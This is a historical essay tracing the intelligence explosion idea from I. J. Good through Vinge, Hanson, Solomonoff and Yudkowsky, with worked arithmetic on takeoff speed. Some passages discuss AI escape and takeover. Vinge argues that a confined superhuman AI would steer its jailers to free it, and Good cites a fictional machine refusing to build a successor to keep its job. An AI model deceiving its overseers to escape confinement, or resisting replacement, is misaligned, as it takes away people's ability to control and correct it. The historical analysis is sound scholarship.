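# Origins of the intelligence explosion idea and of the terms "hard takeoff" and "soft takeoff"

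## I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, 1958 to 1965

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical runaway growth in the abilities of machines. People build a machine that can design a better machine, which designs a better one still, and so on until machines far surpass human intelligence. The British statistician Irving John Good sketched the idea in a lecture at IBM in December 1958, then named it and gave it its usual form in a 1965 paper.

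Whether the improvement runs away or peters out after a few rounds is a separate question from how long it takes. A runaway could in principle last an afternoon or a century. People now call the period between roughly human-level AI and superintelligence (an intellect far beyond the best human minds) the "takeoff", and those who agree that there will be one still disagree about its length, from days to decades. Good is mostly remembered for his answer to the question about the runaway, but he also discussed the timing.

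Good came to the subject through codebreaking. According to the filmmaker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Britain's chess champion recruited him to the codebreaking centre at Bletchley Park a year into the Second World War. He became chief statistician to Alan Turing, the founder of the theory of computation, and was one of the main users of Colossus, an early electronic computer. Good and Turing talked about thinking machines and automatic chess players. They also played a lot of chess, which Good won.

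Turing came close to the idea in a 1951 lecture. He said that once machine thinking had started, the machines would soon outstrip human powers, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. But he described them sharpening their wits by talking to each other, not by building successors. A year later the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch described a proposal by the mathematician John von Neumann that came closer. In this proposal, simple machines can only make machines simpler than themselves, but a machine above a certain complexity could assemble a copy of itself and, since it can learn, go on to make others better adapted to their surroundings. The proposal still lacked the loop in which machines get better at making better machines.

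### The lecture at IBM

Good described an intelligence explosion on the last page of *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), a lecture he gave on 17 December 1958, which IBM printed the following June. Barrat dates the idea to talks of 1962, which is several years too late. The lecture was mainly an assessment of the perceptron, a network of artificial neurons that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt hoped would learn to tell shapes apart without anybody programming the distinction. Good was rather unenthusiastic about the perceptron. He wrote that Rosenblatt seemed to have withdrawn all his theorems, and he listed the choice of a good name first among Rosenblatt's achievements.

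Part of the idea of a runaway already appears in the middle of the lecture, where Good defines learning. An organisation with an aim and a procedure for achieving it learns if it modifies the procedure in the light of experience in a way that tends to improve it. The method of modification is itself a procedure, which Good calls "type II", and improving that method is type II learning, "and so on". He adds that an automaton able to detect when it had found a better way of classifying its experiences could reward itself, and so improve at times without responding to the outside world. These ideas are close to what later writers call recursive self-improvement, in which each improvement makes a system better at the next round of improving. But Good used them to speculate about the layers of the cortex and didn't connect them to his conclusion.

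Good concludes that once somebody has designed a good enough machine, at a cost of, say, $100 million, they can use it to design an even better one, and at this point "an 'explosion' will clearly occur". He expects people to hand all the problems of science and technology over to the machines and no longer need to work. His only comments on safety in the lecture are that whether this leads to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race will depend on how the machines handle the problem, and that the important thing is therefore to give them the aim of serving human beings.

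Good also estimated that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years to develop, give or take a factor of 1.5, which means it would arrive between 1972 and 1988. This estimate assumed that it would happen within a hundred years, which he thought more likely than not. He saw the number of neurons in the cortex as an obstacle, but thought electronic parts might be a million times as fast as neurons within ten years. He also argued that engineers can make intelligent choices, whereas natural evolution is wasteful and blind.

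In a short paragraph that follows, which people quote much less often, Good wrote that probably no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near "the critical size". In that case the world would go from having no good machine to having plenty of superb ones after "only a very short transition period". He therefore thought it especially important to simulate intelligence on ordinary computers, since this would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

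Good's vocabulary comes from nuclear physics, where a lump of uranium below the critical size does little and a slightly larger one sustains a chain reaction. Turing had borrowed it in 1950, when he compared most human minds to a pile below critical size. Good used it to make a claim about takeoff speed, decades before anybody used the term, and proposed slowing progress by doing the work that yields intermediate machines, so that the world would have warning.

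Good, however, expects a short transition because he thinks any machine below the threshold would be useless, so people would have no intermediate machines to get used to. Oddly, his reason has nothing to do with how fast a machine can redesign itself. He was wrong that less intelligent machines would be useless. By about 2013, as Barrat points out, artificial neural networks were already used in speech and handwriting recognition, credit approval and robot control, and none of those systems was anywhere near human intelligence overall. A takeoff might still be abrupt for other reasons, but Good's argument doesn't show that it would be.

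Between the lecture and the famous paper, Good published a version of the argument in a 1962 book chapter. Luke Muehlhauser (2016) quotes it at length in a study of past AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. Good argued that if engineers could build a machine with a small lizard's latent intelligence, they could probably match a human baby at many times the expense, and the baby Newton or better with "a further small percentage increase in cost". They would educate this machine, teach it its own construction, and ask it for a larger and far more economical machine. He guessed that this would happen in 1978 and cost 10 to the power 8.7 ± 1.0 dollars, or about $500 million give or take a factor of ten. The chapter still describes an explosion of science, and Good first described an explosion of intelligence in the later paper.

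### The paper of 1965

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the assertion, made there without argument, that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Barrat connects this claim with the Cold War, as Good himself did when he looked back on it in 1998.

Good makes the argument in a few lines at the start of the second part. He defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of these activities, he argues, so a machine of this kind could come up with better ones still. The result would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how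 to keep it under control". Good finds it curious that this point is so seldom made outside science fiction, and cites the IBM lecture, the 1962 chapter, and a book review he published in 1951.

The proviso often drops out when people quote the passage, and it's stranger than it looks. Good does not assume that the builders will know how to control the machine. He expects to learn that from the machine, which means it has to be cooperative before anyone has the means of making it so. (Vernor Vinge, the novelist and mathematician who popularised the idea of a technological Singularity, thought in 1993 that Good had stopped short of the most disturbing consequences.)

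One of the two objections Good then addresses comes from a science fiction story in which a machine declines to design a better machine because it doesn't want to lose its job. He replies that this need not prevent an explosion, because the machine could gradually improve itself "out of all recognition" by acquiring new equipment. An explosion could therefore happen through a series of new machines or through one machine that keeps improving itself.

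The other, more serious objection came from B. V. Bowden, who argued on British television in August 1962 that building a machine merely as clever as a person would be pointless, because people already have an easier way of producing human brains. Good agrees that a machine of ordinary attainments would be a waste of money, but he sees no reason to stop at human level. He thinks it "fairly probable" that if engineers could build such a machine at all, they could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost.

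Nothing in the paper supports the figure of double, and the size of the figure matters. If an ultraintelligent machine costs only twice as much as one of ordinary intelligence, the stage of human-level AI will be brief, because whoever can afford the ordinary machine will soon have the ultraintelligent one. If it costs a thousand times as much, there could be a long period in which expensive machines do the work of ordinary people. The 1962 chapter had at least a hint of an argument, since an ordinary baby and the baby Newton presumably have much the same sort of brain. But that argument only covers intelligence up to Newton's level, and Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one far beyond that.

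Because the machine would be so expensive, Good estimated its value, half in jest. C. F. Carter had estimated that the economist John Maynard Keynes was worth at least £100,000 million to the world. Good used that amount as a unit and suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a "megakeynes", since it would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely. Simulating every neuron of a brain at ten dollars each might cost a hundred billion dollars, or roughly a third of a keynes at the exchange rate of the time. He doubted that anyone would invest more than a "millikeynes", and even that might be hard to raise before the machine was built.

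In pounds, one keynes is 10^11, a megakeynes 10^17 and a millikeynes 10^8. A gamble that costs c and pays V with probability p breaks even when pV = c, so here

p = 10^8 / 10^17 = 10^-9,

one chance in a billion. (The transcription of the paper that circulates online has the chance of success as "108", with a note to check the superscript. It was probably 10^-8. Good's own round figures give 10^-9, and for his purposes the difference hardly matters.) On this reckoning almost any serious attempt is worth funding.

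Good also says, in passing, that "the sign is uncertain", because the human race might become redundant. This uncertainty can undo his calculation. Suppose that a machine that works is worth plus one megakeynes with probability q and minus one megakeynes otherwise. Its average value is then (2q − 1) megakeynes. At q = 0.6, the break-even chance of success rises to five in a billion, which doesn't change the conclusion. At q = 0.5, no chance of success justifies spending anything, and below that, the project becomes worse as its chance of success rises. The decision therefore depends almost entirely on q, which Good does not estimate.

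All this takes up about four of the paper's roughly fifty pages, and most of the paper is a theory of the brain. The psychologist Donald Hebb had proposed that a concept corresponds to a large assembly of neurons, scattered through the cortex, that keeps itself active for a moment. Good adds subassemblies, smaller groups that stay active after the whole assembly has died down and make related assemblies more likely to fire. In his theory, the meaning of a statement to a person is physically the set of subassemblies it leaves active.

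Good argued that a machine should work with meaning because it would then have fewer associations to store. Suppose each proposition can be worded in a hundred ways. A mind that stored associations between wordings would need 100 × 100 = 10,000 of them for every one between propositions. Good says the figure of a hundred is a pure guess, but there must be some reduction of this kind, and he thinks it explains why people remember what they read but forget how it was worded.

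From this he infers that the machine will probably be "ultraparallel", with a vast artificial neural network whose units might communicate by microscopic radio transmitters. It will need to be very good at ordinary language, so that its instructor can teach it rapidly and it can later teach the instructor. The instructor will train it with positive and negative reinforcement, much as one trains a child. A connection that contributes to a success will have a small chance of strengthening by one step, and one that goes unused will have a small chance of weakening by one. A detailed theory of semantics might not be necessary, because the network would largely handle semantics by itself.

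### Whether the explosion follows

Good's argument has a gap where he writes "unquestionably", and the philosopher David Chalmers fills it most carefully in *The Singularity* (2010). His first step is that a machine better than humans at designing machines can design one more intelligent than the most intelligent machine humans can design. If humans designed the first machine, it can therefore design a machine more intelligent than itself.

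Good's inference is valid if "better at designing" means "able to reach better designs". But it might only mean reaching the same designs sooner or with fewer resources, in which case the machine could be no more able than people to design something better. Good also compares his machine with "any man however clever", taken singly, although thousands of people drawing on a century of engineering would presumably have built it. A machine that outdoes each of them might not outdo all of them together.

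An explosion takes more than one step, and Chalmers sets out the rest as an induction. Every machine in the line must create another that exceeds it in intelligence by at least as much as the first machine of greater than human intelligence exceeded its own creator. This requires an assumption that Good never states, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. It holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Chalmers regards it as the most crucial assumption in the argument and the most promising one to challenge. It could fail if intelligence has an upper limit, if more intelligent systems are not much better designers, or if returns diminish, so that a gain of 10% in one generation yields 5% in the next and 2.5% in the one after.

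How quickly the machines improve depends on how each gain compares with the one before. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale, its successor scores 110, and each later gain is r times the previous one. After n generations the score is 100 + 10(1 − r^n)/(1 − r), or 100 + 10n when r is 1.

| Generation | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 115 | 120 | 125 |
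| 3 | 117.5 | 130 | 147.5 |
| 5 | 119.4 | 150 | 231.9 |
| 10 | 119.98 | 200 | 1,233 |
| Limit | 120 | none | none |

All three lines fit Good's inference as worded, since every machine designs a better one. With r = 0.5, the infinite series of improvements adds up to only 20 points, which no one would call an explosion. With r = 1, the machines improve steadily without limit. Only r = 1.5 looks like what Good had in mind.

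Even if the gains shrink, their total might still be enough. For any r below 1, the gains add up to 10/(1 − r), so at r = 0.95 the series levels off at 300, three times its starting value. Chalmers similarly says that the thesis only has to hold for a certain class of systems and for enough steps to reach superintelligence, which he sets at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse.

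Another difficulty is that r depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Chalmers notes that if the argument works for one measure, it will almost certainly fail for some rescaled one, such as its logarithm. Taking logarithms of the middle column turns its steady gains into shrinking ones, although the machines are the same. He proposes either requiring measures that fit ordinary intuitions about who is cleverer than whom, or replacing intelligence with a specific capacity that can be used to increase itself, such as programming ability. The second option seems better because people can at least test programming ability.

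Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist whose first essays on the subject date from 1996, later began his monograph *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* with Good's paragraph. In the abstract, which he posted online as *New report*, he calls "returns on cognitive reinvestment" the key issue, meaning how much better a mind you get when you use the present one's output to build the next. This is the same quantity as r. He proposed that people formalise the curves and did not claim that anyone already knew them.

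The table also has no column for time. At r = 1.5, the score passes 1,200 in ten weeks if each generation takes a week, and in a century if each takes ten years. Chalmers distinguishes Good's intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which faster hardware makes each design cycle shorter than the last, and notes that either could logically happen without the other. Even with the missing premise supplied, Good's 1965 argument leaves the length of the takeoff open. Concluding that it would be fast requires a further assumption, such as the critical size of 1958 or the doubled cost that he suggested to Bowden.

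### How the guesses turned out

Good's predicted dates were wrong. He gave 1972 to 1988 in the lecture and 1978 in the chapter. In 1965 he wrote that an ultraintelligent machine was "more probable than not" within the twentieth century, and by 1970, Muehlhauser found, he had moved his estimate to about 1994, plus or minus ten years. His estimate of the time remaining had grown from 20 years in 1958 to 24 years in 1970. Others were optimistic too. Muehlhauser puts the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973, and in a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected adult human-level systems within 20 years. But 42% thought it would take more than 50, so Good was towards the optimistic end even then.

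He did much better at predicting what the machines would be like. Today's leading AI systems are very large artificial neural networks that run on highly parallel hardware, handle ordinary language with ease, and are trained partly by reinforcement. Their grasp of meaning comes from training, without anyone having first solved the problems of semantics. Predicting this was risky in 1965. Muehlhauser cites a standard textbook history according to which funding for neural networks dwindled to almost nothing after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published their negative results in 1969. Good was wrong about the radio transmitters, and the child-like schooling he imagined is little like learning from enormous quantities of text. He also expected designers to need a better understanding of the human brain or human thought, but they seem to have needed less than he supposed.

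Good later changed his mind about whether an intelligence explosion would be beneficial. When the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award in 1998, he submitted a short biography, written in the third person, which nobody read out at the ceremony. Leslie Pendleton, his assistant and friend of thirty years, gave Barrat a copy. In it, Good recalls the opening sentence of the 1965 paper and says he now suspects that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction".

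Barrat calls this a U-turn, which is a bit strong. Good had already mentioned extermination in 1958, and in 1965 he was uncertain whether the effect would be good or bad. In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good 1970), he suggested founding an association to deal with the dangers of an ultraintelligent machine. He also doesn't take back the explosion in the passage that Barrat prints. But he had lost the hope that people would stay in charge of it. He wrote of himself, "He thinks we are lemmings", and he thought that international competition made it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over.

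## Vernor Vinge's Singularity essay of 1993

Vernor Vinge came to the intelligence explosion through science fiction. He taught mathematics at San Diego State University, and the first story he sold in the United States, which appeared in 1966, was about raising a chimpanzee's intelligence to the human level. He discovered Good's paper later, as he told Blaschke in a 2003 interview. Vinge gave the idea the name most people now know it by, the Singularity, and predicted a range of dates for it that has not yet ended.

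### Where the word came from

The word "singularity" was applied to technological progress as early as the 1950s. In *John von Neumann*, a memoir of his late friend, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation between them about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not continue as people knew them. Ulam doesn't make clear which of them used the word, and he doesn't mention intelligent machines. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value. Both men would have known this, though the phrase may have been only a figure of speech.

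Vinge first used the term "singularity" on a panel at an AI conference in 1982, and first put it in print in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction reproduces the key passage in its *Singularity* entry. Vinge wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a point nobody could see past, which he compared to the "knotted space-time" inside a black hole. His immediate complaint was that a writer who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

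Vinge chose the word "singularity" because we can't understand what lies beyond it, though many people have taken it to mean infinite speed. In *Singular Visionary* (Kelly 2010), an interview that first ran in *Wired* in the 1990s, Kevin Kelly described a singularity as the point where a mathematical function goes infinite. Vinge replied that he used the name because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (Vinge 2005), his notes for a later lecture, defines a mathematical singularity as a place where some regularity fails, not necessarily one where anything becomes infinite. The function |x| has one at zero, where its value is 0 but its slope jumps from −1 to 1, so extending the left-hand line past zero gives the wrong values.

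According to *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024), a transcript of a 2008 interview, the roboticist Hans Moravec told Vinge in 1982 that he agreed with everything except the name "singularity". Moravec intended to take part in the transition himself, and he thought it would look smooth to a participant.

### Four routes and a range of dates

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, set out the full argument at a symposium that NASA sponsored in March of that year. He thought that greater-than-human intelligence could arise in four ways:

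- Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks might wake up, together with their users.
- The interfaces between computers and people might become so intimate that the users would count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the human brain.

Vinge takes the number of routes as a reason for confidence. If each of the four had a 30% chance of success and they were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.7^4, or about 76%. But he also says the first three depend largely on better computer hardware, and in a later comment he adds that the fourth does too, indirectly. The routes could therefore fail together, so the chance that at least one succeeds may not be much higher than the chance for a single route.

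Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, largely because computer hardware had improved at a remarkably steady rate for decades. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been saying this for thirty years already, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge knew how uncertain the hardware estimates were. At a 1992 workshop, most participants accepted Moravec's view that computers would match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years, between 2002 and 2032. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another suspected that single neurons do far more computing than generally believed, so that hardware might fall short by a factor of ten billion. If hardware power doubles every two years, closing the first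 gap takes about 20 years and closing the second about 66.

Enough hardware wouldn't guarantee the software. Vinge expected many false starts, and therefore thought that self-aware machines would arrive only once hardware was well beyond the brain's. Ten years later he decided that he had underplayed the problem. In comments from 2003 that accompany a reprint, Vinge (2013), in *Technological Singularity*, calls it the strongest argument against a Singularity that people may never learn to organise the parts into something superhuman. He offers a half-serious law, on which the effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of hardware:

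E = k log H.

Each doubling of H then adds the same amount to E. Exponential growth in hardware would produce only steady gains in what the machines can do, not a runaway.

### Why progress would speed up

Vinge argues for the runaway by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection can work, because a species has to try each solution in the world and many of its members die from the bad ones. People can try solutions in their heads first, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster. Computers will run such simulations faster still. Greater-than-human intelligences could also work on creating even more intelligent ones, "on a still-shorter time scale".

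Vinge does not calculate how fast this would be, but he plainly had something very quick in mind. He writes of change "perhaps in the blink of an eye" and cites Greg Bear's story "Blood Music", about engineered cells that become intelligent, as a picture of major changes within hours. He asks what happens "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the event, and admits he can offer only analogies. The 1993 essay does not use the word "takeoff". Vinge was using "hard takeoff" and "soft takeoff" by 1998, and he added a passage about them to the essay in 2003.

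### Whether such a machine could be a tool

Good had made everything depend on the machine being docile. Vinge quotes his 1965 passage and credits him with capturing "the essence of the runaway", but objects that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. The comparison is a fair warning against assuming that a more intelligent being will serve a less intelligent one. It doesn't show that one never could, because these animals didn't design humans or help decide what humans would want. Vinge partly concedes this when he says that people, as the initiators, are free to establish the initial conditions, though he adds that the right way to do so may not be clear.

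Vinge also argues against the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, who had proposed in 1986 that superhuman machines be kept behind physical barriers or rules so that their results could be used safely. He asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house, with limited access to data, by masters who think a million times more slowly, so that one year for the prisoner is about 32 seconds for them. Over a period of years, he argues, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom.

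The ratio also puts the prisoner at a disadvantage, which Vinge doesn't mention. If the masters reply once an hour, the prisoner waits 114 years for each reply and has very little to learn from. A careful jailer could exploit this. But Drexler wanted people to use the machine's results, and any result they act on could give it a way out, so the objection weakens Vinge's argument without refuting it.

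Vinge calls a mind of this sort, human in quality but much faster, "weakly superhuman". Strong superhumanity would take more than speed. To illustrate this, he asks whether a dog's mind, run fast enough to live through a thousand years of dog life, would gain any human insight. He finds it hard to describe a strongly superhuman mind, but expects that such minds could exchange thoughts much faster than speech allows, and could copy and merge parts of themselves. He thinks that most speculation about superintelligence considers only the weak kind. His own argument from faster simulation has the same limitation, because it explains why a faster mind would do more work but not how a better kind of mind would arise.

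Vinge objects to built-in rules, such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, because of competition. Rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than one without them, and people competing with each other would favour the more dangerous models. He similarly doubts that a ban could work, because the military and economic advantages of automation are so great that a country forbidding it would only ensure that somebody else got it first. His argument depends on safety greatly reducing a machine's ability. If the reduction were small, or if buyers preferred machines they could trust, competition would favour dangerous machines less strongly.

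### Intelligence amplification

If people can neither prevent nor confine a superintelligence, they might try to become superintelligent themselves. Vinge used the term intelligence amplification, or IA, for raising human intelligence with computers or biology instead of building a separate AI. He thought IA was very likely the easier way to reach superintelligence, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in humans, and building on that ought to be easier than first working out what people are and then reproducing all of it in machines. He thought someone with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test.

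Some of his proposals were modest, such as letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments. He also suggested brain links for stroke victims, who would benefit greatly from even 100 bits per second, and experiments giving developing animal embryos access to simulated neural structures. He thought the Internet was making the fastest progress and might bring about the Singularity before anything else did.

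Vinge had hoped to find that intelligence amplification (IA) was clearly safer, since people would take part in the change themselves, but he was sure only that it might give them more options. One of his reviewers warned that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that millions of years of evolution had shaped humans for deadly competition, so a mind built from scratch might be more benign than an amplified human.

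Vinge's forecast that intelligence amplification (IA) would be easier than AI has not held up so far. The most capable systems of 2026 are AI programs, and surgeons still implant brain interfaces mainly for medical reasons. Developers trained neural networks on human writing, without the full account of human nature that Vinge thought the AI route required.

### The argument over speed in 1998

Five years after the essay, the economist Robin Hanson sought close scrutiny of the idea by inviting comments from 34 people, including Good (Hanson 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). Thirteen replied, and a two-week debate followed on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for technological optimists.

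By then Vinge claimed only that progress after the Singularity would be "qualitatively less understandable". Hanson found this hard to object to, but he questioned the timing. In *Singularity*, a post of 7 September, Hanson (1998) wrote that most thoughtful people would accept enormous changes over a billion years, whereas Vinge expected them within a few years of the first superhuman AI. The only support Hanson could find for this was the analogy with evolution, which he read as a claim that progress speeds up as the processors involved get faster.

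He saw two problems with that claim if progress is measured by economic growth. First, growth rates had risen greatly over the hundred thousand years up to about 1900, while human brains ran at the same speed. Second, computers had since become enormously faster without much effect on growth. The first problem also applies to Vinge's own example, since people presumably did not outpace natural selection by having faster neurons than other apes.

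The programmer Hal Finney (1998) replied the same day that Vinge probably didn't mean anything so simple. Finney suggested that primitive simulation tools might make no difference until they passed some threshold. He added that computers still did very little of the world's thinking, but on current trends they would do most of it within a few decades. If they had methods as good as people's, and thousands and then billions of times the power, the ability to solve problems might grow in proportion.

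Hanson thought this a plausible way to look at growth, but answered that it would give a doubling time of perhaps two years, which might not be fast enough for Vinge. Some arithmetic shows how both of them could be right. Let human thinking power stay at H, while computing power C doubles every two years. Over the next two years, the total is multiplied by

(H + 2C)/(H + C) = 1 + C/(H + C).

The total therefore grows every two years by exactly the share that computers already have. When they do 0.1% of the thinking, it grows by 0.1% in two years, too little for anyone to notice. About twenty years later they do half, and it grows by 50%. This looks like Finney's threshold. But however large the share becomes, the total can never more than double every two years. That is about 3% a month, roughly as much as the world economy now grows in a year. Even that rate is much too slow for the events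 that Vinge imagined happening in a month or two.

The calculation holds the doubling time of computers fixed, as Hanson did explicitly. Vinge and Good expected machines to take over the design work, which might shorten that time. Hanson was right that nobody had shown by how much. His evidence from past growth can't settle the question, because people were doing most of the thinking throughout that growth.

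Vinge himself answered on 16 September with possible scenarios and how likely he thought they were, but he gave no argument about speed. Hanson, who had assumed that Vinge had a specific analysis in mind, concluded that "singularity" just meant that big changes would come when there were superhumans.

### The dates in late 2026

Vinge stood by his dates for the rest of his life. In notes for another talk, Vinge (2010) wrote that he still expected the Singularity between 2005 and 2030, barring catastrophe. In Roland Berger's *Should we fear AI and singularity?* (2018), he again said that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence had not arrived by 2030, assuming it was possible.

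As of December 2026, this range has four years left. The essay's abstract made a looser prediction, that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, or by March 2023. By 2010 Vinge was describing the threshold as surpassing humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension". No publicly known system does that yet, although the best ones outdo most experts at some kinds of mathematics and programming.

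In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) also described signs that the forecast was failing: large software projects would collapse more and more spectacularly, buyers would lose interest in faster hardware that nobody could exploit, and manufacturers would slow down. Instead, AI systems now write much of the code at the companies that develop them, and those companies want more chips than they can get. That makes 2030 look much more plausible than it did in 1993, and Vinge's dates have already held up better than Good's.

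Vinge was less successful at picturing the lead-up to the Singularity. He thought the decisive event might surprise even the researchers, and imagined one of them protesting that "all our previous models were catatonic". That event has not happened, but the models built so far are not catatonic, and huge numbers of people already use them.

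## Yudkowsky's early writing on self-improving AI, 1996 to 2002

Eliezer Yudkowsky took the idea of the Singularity from Vinge, whom he read as a teenager, and decided that someone should make it happen sooner. He was 17 when he announced an essay called "Staring into the Singularity" on 18 November 1996. Yudkowsky (1996) said it would show how incomprehensible beings smarter than humans would be, which was Vinge's theme. The essay also proposed an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" Less than five years later he was writing at book length about how to make the first superintelligence benevolent.

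Yudkowsky has since called everything he wrote up to 2002 completely obsolete. People still use several of the arguments.

### The halving series

Yudkowsky kept revising the essay, and most copies in circulation are late versions. *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998) preserves an earlier wording of its best-known passage, which Hanson quoted as the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive economic growth.

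The passage starts from the fact that computers double in performance every couple of years while humans do the research. At that rate, Yudkowsky estimated, computers would match the human brain in about 2035. If AIs running on those computers then take over the research, they need two years to double computer speeds. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling, which still takes two years of work as they experience it, takes one calendar year. The doubling after that takes six months, and six months later "the computing power goes to infinity".

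The figures are right. The doublings take

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years,

and infinitely many of them fit into that time. By version 1.2.5, Yudkowsky (2001), in *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5*, opened with this argument in the form of a question. The blogger Laurel Papworth copied out the opening (Papworth 2005, *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*), in which the numbers come together in 2021, and Yudkowsky adds that he would like to do it sooner.

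The argument assumes that research speeds up in exact proportion to processor speed, that each doubling takes the same amount of work as the last, that no step takes a fixed amount of time, and that no physical limit intervenes. The assumption about fixed steps is the easiest to test with numbers. Suppose that manufacturing the chips takes three months of each two-year cycle, and that faster thinking doesn't shorten this time.

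| Doublings | Speed | Years at the ordinary rate | Years with three fixed months per doubling | Years in the halving series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 3.1 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| 10 | about 1,000 | 20 | 6.0 | 4, less 34 hours |
| 20 | about a million | 40 | 8.5 | 4, less 2 minutes |

No doubling can take less than three months, so the improvement never becomes infinite. Progress still accelerates, so a thousandfold improvement takes six years instead of twenty.

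Physical limits would also stop the series. If a chip that takes a billion steps a second became a million times as fast, light would travel only about 0.0003 millimetres during each step, much less than the width of the chip. And if each doubling took twice as much work as the one before, the greater speed would only offset the extra work, and every doubling would still take two years.

Hanson disputed the first assumption, pointing out that the human population had tripled since 1930 without a matching fall in the time computers took to double. He also doubted that doubling the number of computer researchers the following year would halve that time. Another list member, Damien Sullivan, pointed out that chip designers already used each generation of computers to design the next. He could see why this would give exponential growth but not why the growth would be explosive.

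Yudkowsky replied that the passage only illustrated positive feedback and did not describe a plausible situation. He called it a "least-case argument" because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any improvement in the quality of thought. This defence is weak, because an argument can establish a minimum only if its assumptions hold, and he had just agreed that they probably didn't.

In a later post, *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky imagined Intel's engineers having to use computers from 1998. He thought it would be "way off base" to expect their progress to fall back to its 1998 level. This means the history of chip design offers little support for the claim about computers that do all the research. It doesn't refute that claim, because Intel's engineers were still doing the thinking.

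### Solomonoff's infinity point

Ray Solomonoff, who had worked since the 1950s on machines that learn by induction, published a more careful derivation of this kind of infinity eleven years before Yudkowsky (Solomonoff 1985, *The time scale of artificial intelligence*). In his version, the machines get cheaper rather than think faster, so a fixed budget buys more and more artificial computer scientists, who in turn make computers cheaper still.

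Let c be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, with the human part equal to 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also starting at 1, and R the rate of spending. Then

dc/dt = R x,

d(ln x)/dt = A c.

The first equation describes buying researchers. In the second, the rate at which computing gets cheaper is proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff assumed that costs halve every four years when c is 1, which makes A equal to (ln 2)/4, or 0.173. Combining the two equations gives

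dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2.

Because of the c² term, c reaches infinity in a finite time for any positive R. Solomonoff put this "infinity point" at 4.62 years for R = 1, meaning that a year's spending at the starting price would buy a second computer science community. He put it at 11.11 years with a tenth of the money and 21.51 years with a hundredth. (Solving the equation exactly gives 4.5, 11.0 and 21.4.) Money therefore matters surprisingly little, since cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long.

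Solomonoff guessed that hardware equal to one human brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines would cost $100 billion then, but only about $100 million by 2025. Spending $10 million a year from that point would lead to infinity around 2036, if people had worked out the software by then. Solomonoff did not believe this result. He wrote that such infinities usually show that the equations have broken down, and predicted growth of at least a hundredfold instead.

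Hanson's objection applies to the second equation too, but weakens it less than one might expect. Suppose that the rate of progress rises only as c^0.3, so that ten times as many researchers merely double it. The model still reaches infinity, just later. But if improvements also become harder to find as computers get better, so that the rate falls as x^0.3, the two effects cancel and growth is only exponential. The result therefore depends less on how well researchers work in parallel than on how quickly they use up the easy ideas.

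### A few big wins or many small ones

By 1998 Yudkowsky's argument relied less on faster processors than on an AI that rewrites itself. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) called this a seed AI, an initial AI built to understand and rewrite its own design. A more intelligent AI can write more efficient code for itself, which makes it more intelligent on the same hardware. If each gain leads to another at least as large, the process sustains itself. Otherwise the AI stalls until its programmers help. He expected it to stall until it understood its own architecture, after which its intelligence would rise suddenly and steeply past human level.

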